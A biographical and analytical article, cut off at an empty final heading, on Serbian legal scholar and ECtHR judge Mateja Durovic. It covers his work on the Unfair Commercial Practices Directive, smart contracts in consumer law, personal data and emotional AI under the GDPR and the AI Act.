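# Mateja Durovic: scholar of consumer and contract law, professor at King's College London and judge in Strasbourg

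## Legal training, the doctoral thesis and Hong Kong, up to 2017

Mateja Durovic, born in Belgrade in 1984, is a Serbian legal scholar who has been a judge of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg since 16 September 2024. King's College London, where he began teaching in 2017, still lists him as a professor on its staff pages. He became known for his work on European consumer contract law and later wrote on digital technology. His surname appears in several spellings. The court's biography, *Mateja Đurović*, uses the Serbian form, as does *Adaptation of Consumer Law to the Digital Age*, his 2020 article in the Belgrade law faculty's journal. Most of his English publications use Durovic.

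### Consumer law, two directives and two courts

Consumer law protects people who buy for private purposes from businesses that have more information and bargaining power. Someone who takes out a phone contract cannot negotiate its terms, can seldom check what the seller tells her, and is unlikely to go to court over thirty euros. Ordinary contract law gives her limited help because it treats the two sides as equals. In Europe, much of the protection comes from EU directives, which require each member state to achieve a set result through its own legislation. Two of these directives matter for Durovic's early work.

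The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 (93/13/EEC) allows a court to examine any term in a consumer contract that the parties did not negotiate individually. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stands if it can work without that term. Terms that set the price or define the main subject of the contract are exempt from this review if they are written in plain, intelligible language.

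The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (2005/29/EC) governs traders' conduct, including advertising, sales talk, silence about important facts and pressure. It works in three steps. An annex lists practices, originally thirty-one, that are always unfair. If a practice is not on the list, the court or authority asks whether it is misleading or aggressive. If it is neither, it is still unfair under a general clause if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005) describe this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, "taking into account social, cultural and linguistic factors". When a trader aims at a particular group, such as children, the test uses the average member of that group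 instead. Member states' rules may be neither laxer nor stricter than the directive, which lawyers call maximum harmonisation.

The two laws also have different consequences. A finding that a term is unfair changes what one customer owes, while an authority or a court can stop an unfair practice and fine the trader. Until 2022, however, EU law gave customers deceived by such a practice no claim of their own.

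The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets both directives, mostly by answering questions from national judges, who then decide the cases themselves. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to a separate organisation, the Council of Europe, and hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Serbia is a member of the Council of Europe but not of the EU, so Durovic, a Serbian lawyer who built his career on EU law, could become Serbia's judge in Strasbourg but not in Luxembourg.

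### From Belgrade to Hong Kong

Durovic graduated in law from the University of Belgrade in 2007 and then worked as a jurist at the law firm Gide Loyrette Nouel until 2009. He earned a master's degree in law at Cambridge in 2009 and another in comparative, European and international law at the European University Institute in Florence in 2010. He stayed at the Institute for his doctorate. His curriculum vitae in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Election of judges to the European Court of Human Rights* (2024) also lists research visits to the Max Planck Institute for private law in Hamburg in 2010 and to Stanford in 2011.

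In 2012 and 2013 he worked in the Legal Service of the European Commission, which advises the Commission on law and represents it in court. His team covered consumer protection, employment, education and health. He returned to Florence as academic assistant to his thesis supervisor, Hans-W. Micklitz, and defended the thesis on 10 July 2014. The other examiners were Giorgio Monti of the same institute, Geraint Howells of the University of Manchester and Viktor Kreuschitz of the EU's General Court. From 2015 to 2017 he was an assistant professor at City University of Hong Kong, where he also directed mooting, the training of students in mock hearings.

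### A line drawn in the 2005 directive

In his thesis, *The impact of the unfair commercial practices directive (2005/29/EC) on contract law* (2014), Durovic argues that the directive had a strong impact on consumer contract law despite Article 3(2), his starting point. Under that provision, the directive is "without prejudice to contract law", and in particular to the rules on the validity, formation and effects of contracts. The clause had a political purpose. Member states guard their contract law, which in many countries is at the centre of an old civil code, and they would have resisted a directive that openly rewrote it.

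Durovic explains his reasoning most clearly in the opening chapter of *European Law on Unfair Commercial Practices and Contract Law* (2016), the book that grew out of the thesis. Commercial practices usually aim at a contract, so the two bodies of law will often apply to the same facts, and a judge who has just found that a seller misled a buyer can hardly ignore that finding when considering the contract. Durovic identifies four areas where the two interact most: the average consumer, the duty to trade fairly, the duty of information, and remedies. He maintains that together these cover the directive's entire system of protection.

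His argument depends heavily on his definitions. He treats as contract law any law that governs the rights, duties or liabilities of the parties to a consumer contract, however a national system classifies it. He uses "Europeanisation of contract law" to mean the making of common European rules, the harmonisation of national ones, and the gradual spread of EU concepts into traditional national doctrine. These broad definitions make his claim easier to prove but less surprising, because they count as impact on contract law much that a traditional civil lawyer would call market regulation.

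Koutsias and Willett (2012) had already suggested, in *The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in the UK*, that the directive might spontaneously "Europeanise" British private law, though they expected domestic rules to keep dominating financial services, where Article 3(9) allows states to be stricter. Durovic's contribution was to treat the question systematically and for the EU as a whole.

### The four channels

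The average consumer comes first because so many of the directive's tests refer to it. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive does not mention the average consumer, but the Court of Justice used the standard to judge a loan contract in *Kásler*, decided in April 2014. A Hungarian bank had lent money in Swiss francs, converting the loan at its buying rate and the instalments at its higher selling rate. The Court held that the clause was plain and intelligible only if an average consumer would both notice the difference between the rates and be able to assess what it would cost him. Durovic cautiously concludes that there is a "noticeable tendency" to apply the standard in contract law too.

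The tendency is real, but the directive may not have caused it. The Court had developed the average consumer standard by 1998, in a case about egg labelling, and the 2005 directive expressly adopts the standard as the Court interprets it. Judges could have applied it in contract law without the directive. Because the standard presumes an attentive reader, it can also leave inattentive borrowers with less protection. It has lasted nonetheless, and in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) the think tank CERRE sees no need to revise it fundamentally, even as the Commission prepares new rules for digital markets.

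Durovic's second channel is the duty to trade fairly. Before the 2005 directive, EU consumer contract law had rules on particular contracts and terms, but no general standard for how a trader must behave. The directive supplied one, and in his account it governs every phase of a consumer contract. The directive's wording supports him, because the "transactional decision" it protects extends beyond the purchase to a decision "to exercise a contractual right in relation to the product", as van Boom, Garde and Akseli (2014) note in their *Introduction* to a volume on the directive.

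A Hungarian case from 2015, *UPC Magyarország*, shows how far this reaches. A cable television customer who wanted to cancel asked which period his last bill covered. The company gave him the wrong end date, he timed his cancellation by it, and the company then demanded payment for the extra weeks. The Court of Justice held that one wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company did not intend to mislead him and he could have found the right date himself. In effect, this is a rule about how a party must perform and end a contract. But the case concerned a fine imposed by the consumer authority, and the Court did not decide whether the customer owed the money.

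Before the directive, according to Durovic, duties to inform consumers were scattered over a dozen directives, each with its own list, which produced what he and others call information overload. The rule on misleading omissions partly replaced these with one general duty to give consumers the material information they need for an informed decision. The list of what counts as material becomes specific once there is an "invitation to purchase", a term the Court defined in 2011 in *Ving Sverige*. The Swedish consumer ombudsman had objected to a travel agency's newspaper advertisement for trips to New York that gave only a starting price of 7,820 kronor. According to IPPT's summary of the ruling, *Konsumentombudsman v Ving* (2011), an invitation to purchase exists as soon as the consumer knows enough about the product and its price to make a decision. The advertisement need not offer a way to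 buy, and a "from" price may be enough.

Durovic's description of the invitation to purchase as a contract law concept *par excellence* seems too strong. The concept determines what an advertiser must disclose, but national rules on offer and acceptance still determine whether anyone has made a contract. His better point is that a trader now owes the consumer legal duties at a stage that many national contract laws treated as mere advertising.

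### A loan with the wrong interest rate

Remedies are the hardest of the four for his argument because the directive provided least for them. The leading case is *Pereničová and Perenič*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2012, and its facts are a good test of the whole thesis. A Slovak couple borrowed 150,000 koruna from a non-bank lender and agreed to repay 6,000 a month for 32 months, then a final instalment of 150,000, for a total of 342,000. The contract gave the annual percentage rate, the standard measure of the cost of credit, as 48.63%, but the Slovak court put the true figure at 58.76%.

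Under the law on unfair commercial practices, the lender has given false information about a price. The practice is misleading if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. This is not hard to show when the gap is ten percentage points. An authority can then prohibit the practice and punish the lender. The 2005 directive does not, however, reduce the couple's debt.

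Under the law on unfair terms, the couple can ask the judge to strike out particular clauses. The Court of Justice held that a finding of an unfair practice is one of the factors a judge may rely on in deciding whether a term is unfair, but that it has no direct effect on the contract's validity. National law may annul the whole contract if that protects the consumer better, but the directive on unfair terms does not require it.

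The couple's remaining option is general contract law, such as the rules on fraud (*dol* in French law). These rules usually require more than an incorrect figure. Fraud, unlike a breach of the 2005 directive, requires proof of dishonesty.

Both camps can cite the judgment. It leaves Article 3(2) intact, since an unfair practice does not undo a contract, but it also lets courts consider the practice when they assess the contract's terms, which a strict separation would not allow. Durovic argues more broadly that such gaps in remedies put pressure on national legislators, some of whom adapted old remedies or created new ones. In 2014, for example, Britain gave misled consumers a right to unwind a contract, normally within 90 days.

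He also describes the reverse effect, in which the law on commercial practices reinforces consumers' rights under contract law. His 2020 article mentions Apple, which faced action in several European countries over misleading statements about the guarantees on its products. A buyer who does not know that the law already gives her a guarantee will not use it, and may pay for a second one. The ban on misleading practices allows an authority to act against a seller who obscures this contractual right.

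### The book, and what the legislator did next

Durovic published a short version of the argument in the *European Review of Private Law* in 2015. That article, *The Subtle Europeanization of Contract Law*, calls the directive a subtle but powerful instrument. The book, from Hart Publishing, has a publication date of 28 July 2016, although his curriculum vitae dates it to 2017. The *Common Market Law Review* and the *Journal of European Consumer and Market Law* both published reviews of it.

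A larger test of Durovic's thesis was Directive 2019/2161, which the EU adopted in November 2019 and which applies from 2022. It amended four consumer directives. It banned fake reviews and the resale of tickets that traders had bought with bots, and it requires the maximum fine for large cross-border infringements to be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned. The important change for the thesis is a new Article 11a in the 2005 directive, which requires every member state to give consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. In his 2020 article, Durovic gives the example of a buyer of a sham coronavirus remedy, who must be able to cancel the purchase and get all her money back. If the Slovak couple had borrowed after the change, they could have based their claim on the false rate itself, subject to conditions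 that national law still sets.

In substance, the reform largely supports Durovic's argument. The legislator accepted that a ban on unfair practices is incomplete if the contracts they produce stay untouched, and the new remedies are contract remedies. But the reform also shows how little the 2005 directive had achieved here by itself. Durovic concedes that its omission of individual remedies was "a big shortcoming", that only a few states had created special remedies for unfair practices, and that victims elsewhere had to rely on the older law. This was the weakest of the four channels, and it took new legislation to make it work properly. The EU also kept its formal position, and Durovic observes with some interest that the 2019 directive still leaves national contract law unaffected on paper.

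National governments have found that hard to reconcile with their actual task. According to a Commission text published by EU Monitor, the Commission has opened nine "targeted dialogues" with national authorities since the end of 2023 to clarify problems in how their laws implement the directive. The rules on individual redress are among the most frequent of those problems. States could copy most of the directive word for word into their own law, but for the remedies and penalties, many had to change several national rules at once.

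## King's College London and the work on smart contracts, 2017 to 2023

Durovic joined the Dickson Poon School of Law at King's College London as a lecturer in July 2017. He became a reader, the rank below professor, in 2019 and a professor with a chair in law and technology in 2023. The chair's title reflected a change in his work, which still covered consumer contracts but increasingly dealt with contracts that software performs.

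### Posts and research centres

His curriculum vitae, which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe published in 2024, lists three other roles at King's: co-director of the Centre for Technology, Ethics, Law and Society (TELOS), director of the Centre for Digital Law and member of the Artificial Intelligence Institute. TELOS, whose founding director was the legal theorist Roger Brownsword, studies how law and ethics should respond to new technology. The institute connects AI researchers from across the university.

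Sources differ on his rank at TELOS. His staff page, King's College London's *Professor Mateja Durovic*, matches the curriculum vitae, but REPHRAIN's October profile, *Mateja Durovic* (2023), calls him deputy director. An article he published four months earlier already gives his title as co-director, so the profile was probably out of date.

Durovic was one of the principal investigators at REPHRAIN, the UK's national research centre on privacy, harm reduction and adversarial influence online. He describes his project there as being on the commercialisation of data. Bristol leads the centre, which brings together computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists, criminologists and others from Bristol, Bath, Edinburgh, King's and University College London. They work on protecting privacy on a large scale, reducing online harm, and balancing individual freedom against the wider social good. The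 £8.6 million in Durovic's curriculum vitae is the budget REPHRAIN reports for the whole centre over three years, not a grant to him. According to the UK government, £7 million of public research money went into the centre.

The sources also differ on the project's dates. Durovic gives July 2020 to June 2023, while the University of Bath's *REPHRAIN* page gives October 2020 to August 2024. A second phase followed and ran until March 2026, but he left for Strasbourg in its first month.

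Durovic co-edited two books published in 2021. *New Directions in European Private Law*, edited with the EU lawyer Takis Tridimas, collects essays on where his original field was heading. *Lawyering in the Digital Age*, published by Cambridge University Press, is about how technology changes the work of lawyers. His co-editors on the second book included Larry DiMatteo and André Janssen. Durovic had already done his first work on the law of technology with Janssen.

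### Can code make a contract?

A smart contract is computer code, usually on a blockchain, that carries out obligations automatically when set conditions are met. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share and no single user can easily alter. Nick Szabo, who devised the idea of smart contracts in the 1990s, wanted to reduce the need for trusted intermediaries such as banks. He compared a smart contract to a vending machine.

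*Contract Formation and Smart Legal Contracts* also uses the vending machine comparison to address the legal question. The owner offers goods for sale by putting them in the machine, and the buyer accepts by choosing an item and paying. The payment is the consideration, the thing of value that English law requires in exchange for a promise. Both people's conduct suggests that they intend a binding deal.

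In *The Formation of Blockchain-based Smart Contracts in the Light of Contract Law* (2018), Durovic and Janssen asked whether smart contracts mark the end of contract formation as lawyers know it or are "just much ado about nothing". A version for a Cambridge handbook, *Formation of Smart Contracts under Contract Law* (2019), goes through the common law's requirements of offer and acceptance, consideration, intention to create legal relations, and capacity. It finds that smart contracts conflict with traditional contract law mainly outside formation. Code enforces itself rigidly while contract law is flexible, the two serve different aims, few people can read code, and code treats everyone alike while consumer law favours the weaker party.

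Suppose a seller puts code on a blockchain that will transfer a digital concert ticket to the first person who sends it €20 in cryptocurrency. Under English law, whether the seller has made an offer depends on how a reasonable person would understand the seller's conduct, so releasing the code on those terms can be an offer. The buyer accepts by sending the money, which is also the consideration. The intention to be bound is that of the people who released and used the code, and courts normally presume it in commercial dealings.

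The analysis is harder when two programs trade and no person sees the deal. In 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal decided such a case, *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trader's program had sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority held the exchange to the contracts. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, they looked at what the trader's programmer knew and believed when he wrote the program. The European Law Institute's *ELI Principles on Blockchain Technology, Smart Contracts and Consumer Protection* (2023) follow a similar approach. Under them, triggering a blockchain transaction may be an offer or an acceptance if others can reasonably understand it as one and attribute it to a party.

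With Franciszek Lech, Durovic turned from the formation of smart contracts to their enforcement. In *The Enforceability of Smart Contracts*, Durovic and Lech (2019) ask whether English contract law must change before courts can enforce these contracts, and contrast it with the law in Italy, which had already recognised their validity. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, advised the government on the question on 25 November 2021. In its summary, *Smart contracts*, the commission concludes that the existing legal framework is "clearly able to facilitate and support" them. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) reported that the commission saw the most difficulty in contracts written entirely in code, both in deciding whether a contract exists and in working out what it means.

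Durovic's staff page and curriculum vitae record that the Law Commission has cited his work, but neither identifies the passage or the point it supported. He criticised the Commission's advice two years after it appeared.

### Rights that code can run, and rights it cannot

Chris Willett, a professor at the University of Essex, had written in 2012 about the 2005 directive's effect on British private law. Durovic and Willett (2023) turn from the formation of contracts to their performance in *A Legal Framework for Using Smart Contracts in Consumer Contracts*, published in the *Modern Law Review*. The article deals mainly with contracts that people make in ordinary language and software then carries out, for example by paying the trader on delivery or taking a default charge from the customer's account.

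They start from the usual premise of consumer law, that consumers are the weaker party, and stress that consumers are also less able to absorb a loss. Better technology may widen consumers' choices, they argue, but will not remove the need for legal rights. They add that some of these rights are time-sensitive, meaning that they protect consumers only if consumers can use them at the right stage. If a refund comes two years late, the buyer is without her money in the meantime, and the longer she waits, the more likely she is to give up.

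Code can handle some time-sensitive rights well. A consumer who buys at a distance generally has 14 days to cancel, counted from a definite event such as delivery. A program could remind her of the deadline, show her a cancel button, stop the original contract and trigger a refund. This might improve on current practice, since few consumers use the right, perhaps because they do not know about it or how to exercise it. The paper acknowledges that ordinary software may do the job just as well. It also identifies a new danger, that someone who steals a customer's digital key could cancel for her. And if she cancels after asking for a service to start within the 14 days, she owes a proportionate sum for what she received, which a person may have to calculate.

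Other rights depend on open-textured standards, legal tests that involve weighing several factors. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires goods to be of a quality that a reasonable person would consider satisfactory, taking into account price, description, durability, safety and appearance, among other things. If they are not, the trader may refuse to replace them when replacement is disproportionately expensive compared with repair. That depends partly on how serious the defect is and whether a repair would significantly inconvenience the customer. A judge deciding whether a term is unfair must consider good faith, the balance between the parties and all the circumstances in which they made the contract.

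A smart contract follows instructions of the form "if this, then that". One could try to turn a standard into such instructions by scoring the factors, for example with ten points for a safety problem and five for a minor defect, and treating any total above a certain number as a breach. Durovic and Willett point out that judges also give the factors values, only less openly, but they object that many of the factors lie outside the product. The code would need information about whether this customer should have noticed the defect when she examined the goods, how much trouble a repair would cause in her household, what competent firms in the trade normally do, and whether she would have agreed to a term if she had been able to negotiate it.

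This is a good objection to a fixed table of points, but it combines two problems, finding the facts and weighing them. A person who knows nothing about the customer's household could not assess her inconvenience either.

### A phone that fails in the fourth month

The difficulty matters mainly in long contracts, because the code keeps collecting money while a complaint is pending. When a contract lasts only a few days, the code finishes and the customer complains in the usual way.

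For example, a customer might sign a 24-month phone contract at £30 a month, £720 in all. The phone develops a fault after the third month, when she has paid £90 and the code is due to collect another £630. Under the 2015 Act, she is past the 30 days in which she could simply have returned the phone, so she must normally accept a repair or replacement first. The trader says she dropped it. If she paid by direct debit, she could tell her bank to stop the payments, which would at least give the trader a reason to answer her. If the code draws on a digital wallet and nobody can stop it, she loses that leverage. She can still sue, but she has to keep paying for the phone in the meantime.

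The authors first consider splitting a long contract into a series of short smart contracts, with time between them for people to settle disputes. They reject this as a general solution because it would often be costly or impractical, and traders may not want it. They propose instead that the law should require code in long consumer contracts to be pausable. When the customer or the code signalled a problem, payments that depend on the disputed point would stop, as would the trader's enforcement measures. The parties would then negotiate, or the code would send the dispute directly to an alternative dispute resolution body, such as an ombudsman. Afterwards the code would resume, change or end, depending on the outcome.

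In the phone case, the customer would press a fault button in month four. If the ombudsman took two months, £60 would stay in her wallet. If he found that she had dropped the phone, the code would collect the arrears and carry on. If he found a defect, payments would restart once she had a working phone.

The example also shows a weakness. The £30 probably covers both the handset and the network, and the network still works. Someone has to decide how much of the payment to suspend before anyone has decided whether the complaint is justified, and a customer who is just short of money can press the same button. The authors ask lawmakers to be as precise as possible about when human intervention starts and ends, which leaves much of the difficulty to whoever drafts the rule. Having the code pay disputed sums to a neutral third party would protect the trader but leave the customer without the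 money.

In its 2021 advice, the Law Commission said that traders "would be well advised" to give consumers a practical means of ending a smart contract. Durovic and Willett object that the commission dealt with the technical means of ending the code but not with how to decide whether the consumer was entitled to end it. They also want traders to have a legal duty to provide such a means, not just advice to do so. That criticism is fair, because a trader who profits from uninterrupted payments has little reason to follow advice.

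The European Law Institute's non-binding principles came closer. They would require traders to code the cooling-off period into a smart contract and to recode any self-enforcing term that proves unfair. These measures give the consumer a remedy after she decides, but the pause is meant to protect her before she does.

### The fallback in the law on aggressive practices

Until Parliament passes a special rule, the authors suggest using the ban on aggressive practices, which regulations of 2008 brought into British law from the 2005 directive. A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, and so makes her take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. One factor in the test is any "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barrier" to using her rights under the contract, and they argue that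 code nobody can pause is such a barrier.

They raise three objections to their own argument. The first is that a barrier may not amount to coercion without further pressure from the trader. They reply that the regulations do not expressly require any. The second is that the barrier may be contractual, since the code performs the contract. They reply that the failure to build in a pause is not one of the contract's terms. The third is that the customer may not have taken any decision, because the code kept collecting payments. They reply that she decides to give up the dispute and keep paying when she could have gone to court or an ombudsman.

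The last reply is the most persuasive, since giving up a claim is a real choice and means losing something. The first is the weakest. The regulations list barriers as a factor in deciding whether there was harassment, coercion or undue influence, not as a substitute for them. An aggressive practice was also a criminal offence, and courts are reluctant to stretch criminal provisions. The authors themselves say that a dedicated rule would be better.

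In April 2025 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the 2008 bans on unfair practices. The Act still bans aggressive practices, so the fallback is still available. The penalty is heavier, as the Competition and Markets Authority can now fine a trader up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

The article also covers firms that design the code for traders. A phone company may have bought its system from a supplier and be unable to change it. Durovic and Willett want regulators to be able to act against designers, and consumers to be able to claim damages from them, particularly when the trader is insolvent. Under the 2008 regulations, a consumer could claim only against the trader she had contracted with or paid, and the law of negligence does not normally compensate purely financial losses of this kind.

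### Stopping what was built not to stop

The authors acknowledge that no one had reported the harm the article describes, and that smart contracts may never become common in consumer markets and may even prove a total failure. Their evidence of existing use is thin and consists mostly of payment apps, ride-sharing and the delivery of digital photographs. One of their examples, the Southeast Asian company Grab, did not yet use a blockchain for its payments.

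They say they are writing early, to prepare for problems rather than wait for them, because technology and markets change quickly and consumers are in a weak position. That is sensible, but the argument does not really depend on the blockchain. Any system that collects money automatically and makes it difficult to object causes the same harm, and ordinary subscription software can do that. The proposal might have been more useful as a rule about automated payment in general.

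Pausing also conflicts with many blockchain users' wish for code that nobody can stop, which spares them from having to trust the other party, a bank or a court. Adding code for human intervention also creates more places for errors. The authors accept both points but still put consumer protection first. In practice, the conflict is smaller on a permissioned blockchain, where only authorised parties can act and a trader can keep the power to interrupt. The authors already consider this type the most suitable for consumer contracts.

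EU lawmakers have since had almost the same dispute. The Data Act of 2023 requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to have a mechanism for safe termination or interruption. The rule does not cover phone contracts, but it is legally similar to the proposed pause. In 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. One of the Commission's reasons, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), is that such a mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains built on unchangeable ledgers. The draft opposes the deletion because it would remove minimum safeguards that keep these contracts secure and controllable. A Frankfurt School policy paper (2026) sides with the Commission and calls the provision impracticable. The changes to the Data Act were still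 under negotiation in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

The EU required some smart contracts to be stoppable, but within two years the Commission wanted to drop the requirement. This suggests that a similar rule for consumer contracts would meet strong resistance. The requirement may still be workable, since some of the Commission's complaints were about vague terms and missing technical standards, which lawmakers could fix.

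### When a machine can weigh the factors

Durovic and Willett found it "hard to see" how a robot could perform such sophisticated legal analysis. That is still true of the "if, then" code they were writing about, but no longer of machines in general. A 2026 language model can read the phone contract, the messages and the repair report, look at photographs of the handset, ask the customer what the fault has cost her, and give a reasoned view on whether the phone was of satisfactory quality. A smart contract could send the dispute to such a model and act on the answer.

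A model may still judge differently from a person. In *Judge AI*, a 2025 paper, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with US federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy did influence the judges. GPT-4o is far weaker than current models, and a war crimes appeal is very different from a complaint about a broken phone. But a test such as significant inconvenience depends on one person's circumstances, and a decision-maker that follows rules strictly may give them too little weight. Some customers, though, would prefer a decision-maker that sympathy cannot influence.

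The remaining case for having humans decide is mostly about authority. If the phone company chooses the model, writes its instructions and pays for it, the company is in effect judging its own dispute, however well the model reasons. The customer also needs someone who can correct a wrong decision and answer for it. An independent ombudsman who used a model would address much of this concern.

The code must stop taking the £30 while a person or a machine examines the phone. But the authors worry mainly about delay, and a model can decide in minutes what might take an ombudsman two months. Their reasoning therefore makes a good case for letting an independent model decide first, provided that a customer who disagrees can take the dispute to a person.

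## Writing on AI, personal data and vulnerable consumers, 2021 to 2025

Much of Durovic's writing from 2021 onwards concerns services that people receive in exchange for their personal data, and the AI systems that learn from that data. Users of a social network, for example, usually pay no money, and the company makes its profit by using their data to sell advertising. In the curriculum vitae that the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe published in 2024, eight of the eleven works he lists as his most important deal with digital technology.

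The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A business needs a legal ground to use such data, such as the person's consent or the need to perform a contract with them. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, so Durovic's first articles on the subject discuss a draft.

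### Paying with data

EU law deals awkwardly with personal data as a means of payment. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 (2019/770) gives consumers contract remedies when they provide personal data instead of money, for example if a "free" photo app does not work. But its recitals state that personal data is not a commodity, because its protection is a fundamental right.

In *Data Protection and Data Commerce*, Durovic and Montanaro (2021) describe an "if" problem and a "how" problem. It is often unclear whether data protection law applies to a trade in data and, where it does, often unclear how. They blame vague legal concepts and the changing nature of data. For instance, sales figures that identify nobody today may identify a customer once a company combines them with another dataset.

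In *A Consumer Law Perspective on the Commercialization of Data* (2021), Durovic and Lech argue that the consumer pays with her consent, not with the data itself. An online shop may use her address to deliver a parcel whether she consents or not, so the address is not a payment. She pays when she lets the shop collect data that it could not otherwise lawfully collect.

Consent to the use of personal data is an unusual thing to trade. Under the GDPR, the customer must give it freely and can withdraw it at any time, and a clear imbalance of power between her and the trader counts against its validity. If the trader cannot rely on the consent, it loses what it bargained for. Durovic and Lech leave open whether withdrawing consent also ends the contract.

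The authors doubt that consent protects consumers much. Companies combine data they collected for one purpose with other data and use it for another purpose. Many sensors have no screen on which to ask for consent. People who say they care about privacy also give it up for small incentives, as an experiment at MIT showed. Stored data also attracts thieves, and the authors cite more than 330,000 complaints about identity theft in the United States, compared with only 60 enforcement actions over weak data security.

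They worry about discrimination for a different reason. An algorithm that sets credit terms bases them partly on how other people with similar data behaved. If expected income or credit rating correlates with ethnic origin, the algorithm can disadvantage an ethnic group without using ethnicity as an input. The customer sees only her own offer, so she has nothing to compare it with.

Durovic and Lech want data protection, consumer and competition law to work together, with the GDPR as the foundation. They criticise the consumer directives for having no rule on which law prevails in a conflict. That criticism is correct for the 2019 reform of the older directives, but the Digital Content Directive already gives data protection law priority.

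Their boldest proposal is that consumer law should examine the value of the exchange. Traditionally, it does not assess whether a consumer got a good deal, as long as the terms on price are clear. But they also observe that nobody may be able to calculate precisely what one person's data is worth, which would make the proposal hard to apply. A rough price has since appeared. In July 2023 the Court of Justice accepted that a social network may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee to users who refuse to have their data processed for advertising. That November Meta, the owner of Facebook, began offering Europeans a version without advertising, at first for €9.99 a month on the web. But Meta chose the figure itself, and in April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million because the choice it gave users between paying and consenting broke EU competition rules for large platforms.

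### Emotions as data

Emotional AI infers people's emotions from data such as their faces, voices or behaviour, and may respond to them. Durovic and Watson (2021), in *Nothing to Be Happy about*, describe hotlines that detect angry callers and pass them to a human, cars that react to tired or aggressive drivers, and a device that releases a calming scent according to the user's heartbeat and breathing. They acknowledge considerable doubt about the accuracy of such systems, especially those that read faces, but think the law should be ready for better ones.

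They see benefits in this, but also think it could allow manipulation. For example, a shopping app could infer from a woman's voice, her messages and the songs she plays that she is sad, and offer her an expensive coat at that moment.

Under the GDPR, the app needs a legal ground to process this data, as with any personal data. The regulation sets stricter conditions for "special categories", such as data that reveals health or political opinions, but emotions are not on the list. Biometric data, which comes from measuring the body or behaviour, counts only when a company uses it to identify someone, and the app uses it to infer the user's mood. Durovic and Watson consider treating mood as health data but fear that this would stretch the category too far, and would prefer to add emotions to the list. They point out that the Commission's 2017 proposal on electronic privacy listed emotions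 alongside medical conditions as highly sensitive information. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal.

Consumer law fits the coat offer better, since the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that distort consumers' economic decisions. Traders must also tell buyers about a product's main characteristics and functionality. Durovic and Watson think these duties could cover emotion detection, including when a software update adds it to a device the customer already owns. They admit that this solution has a weakness, since consumers will miss one more notice among all the others. *AI, Consumer Data Protection and Privacy* (2022), a handbook chapter, looks more closely at how consumer law could make emotional AI serve consumers' needs.

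They criticise the draft AI Act most sharply. Much of this criticism follows BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations. The final Act addressed several of the objections.

| Objection to the 2021 draft | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| "Emotion recognition" covers only systems that use biometric data, and only data that can identify a person | Still only biometric data, but the data need not identify anyone |
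| The ban on manipulation requires an intention to distort behaviour | The effect is enough |
| The ban covers physical and psychological harm, not economic harm | It covers any significant harm, including financial harm |
| Only age and disability count as vulnerabilities | A person's social or economic situation also counts, but a passing mood does not |
| The ban on scoring people's trustworthiness binds only public authorities | It also binds companies |
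| Emotion recognition is high-risk only in policing and border control | It is high-risk generally, and unlawful at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons |

The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools took effect on 2 February 2025, the date Santalu gives businesses in *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act?* The Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those that cover emotion recognition until as late as December 2027. According to PYMNTS, a paper by Bouchagiar criticises the final Act for rejecting the European Parliament's unconditional ban on police use and settling for limited duties with exceptions.

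For consumers, the first row of the table matters most. If the shopping app analysed the woman's voice, it would be an emotion recognition system and the company would have to tell her so, but this would not apply if it used only her messages and songs, because these are not biometric data. A chatbot that inferred from a user's words that he was lonely would also fall outside the definition, although people tell chatbots a great deal about how they feel. Durovic and Watson identified this gap in 2021, and it is more serious now that language models can infer moods from ordinary text. The ban on manipulation might still apply, but it requires significant harm, and the sale of one overpriced coat would probably not meet that test. The 2005 directive therefore still protects consumers better against that kind of selling. Durovic returned to the subject in a 2024 book chapter on the privacy of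 emotions, which covers the law from the GDPR to the AI Act.

Emotional AI can also cause unintended harm. Durovic and Watson mention research by Andrew McStay suggesting that toys that use it may affect a child's emotional development. They do not discuss compensation, and Durovic appears to have published nothing on who pays when an AI product causes harm. The EU's main law on that question is the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026, according to Shoosmiths' *Product liability redefined* (2025). The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* treats it as an open question whether the directive can support claims over chatbots that contribute to addiction or depression.

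### The terms nobody reads

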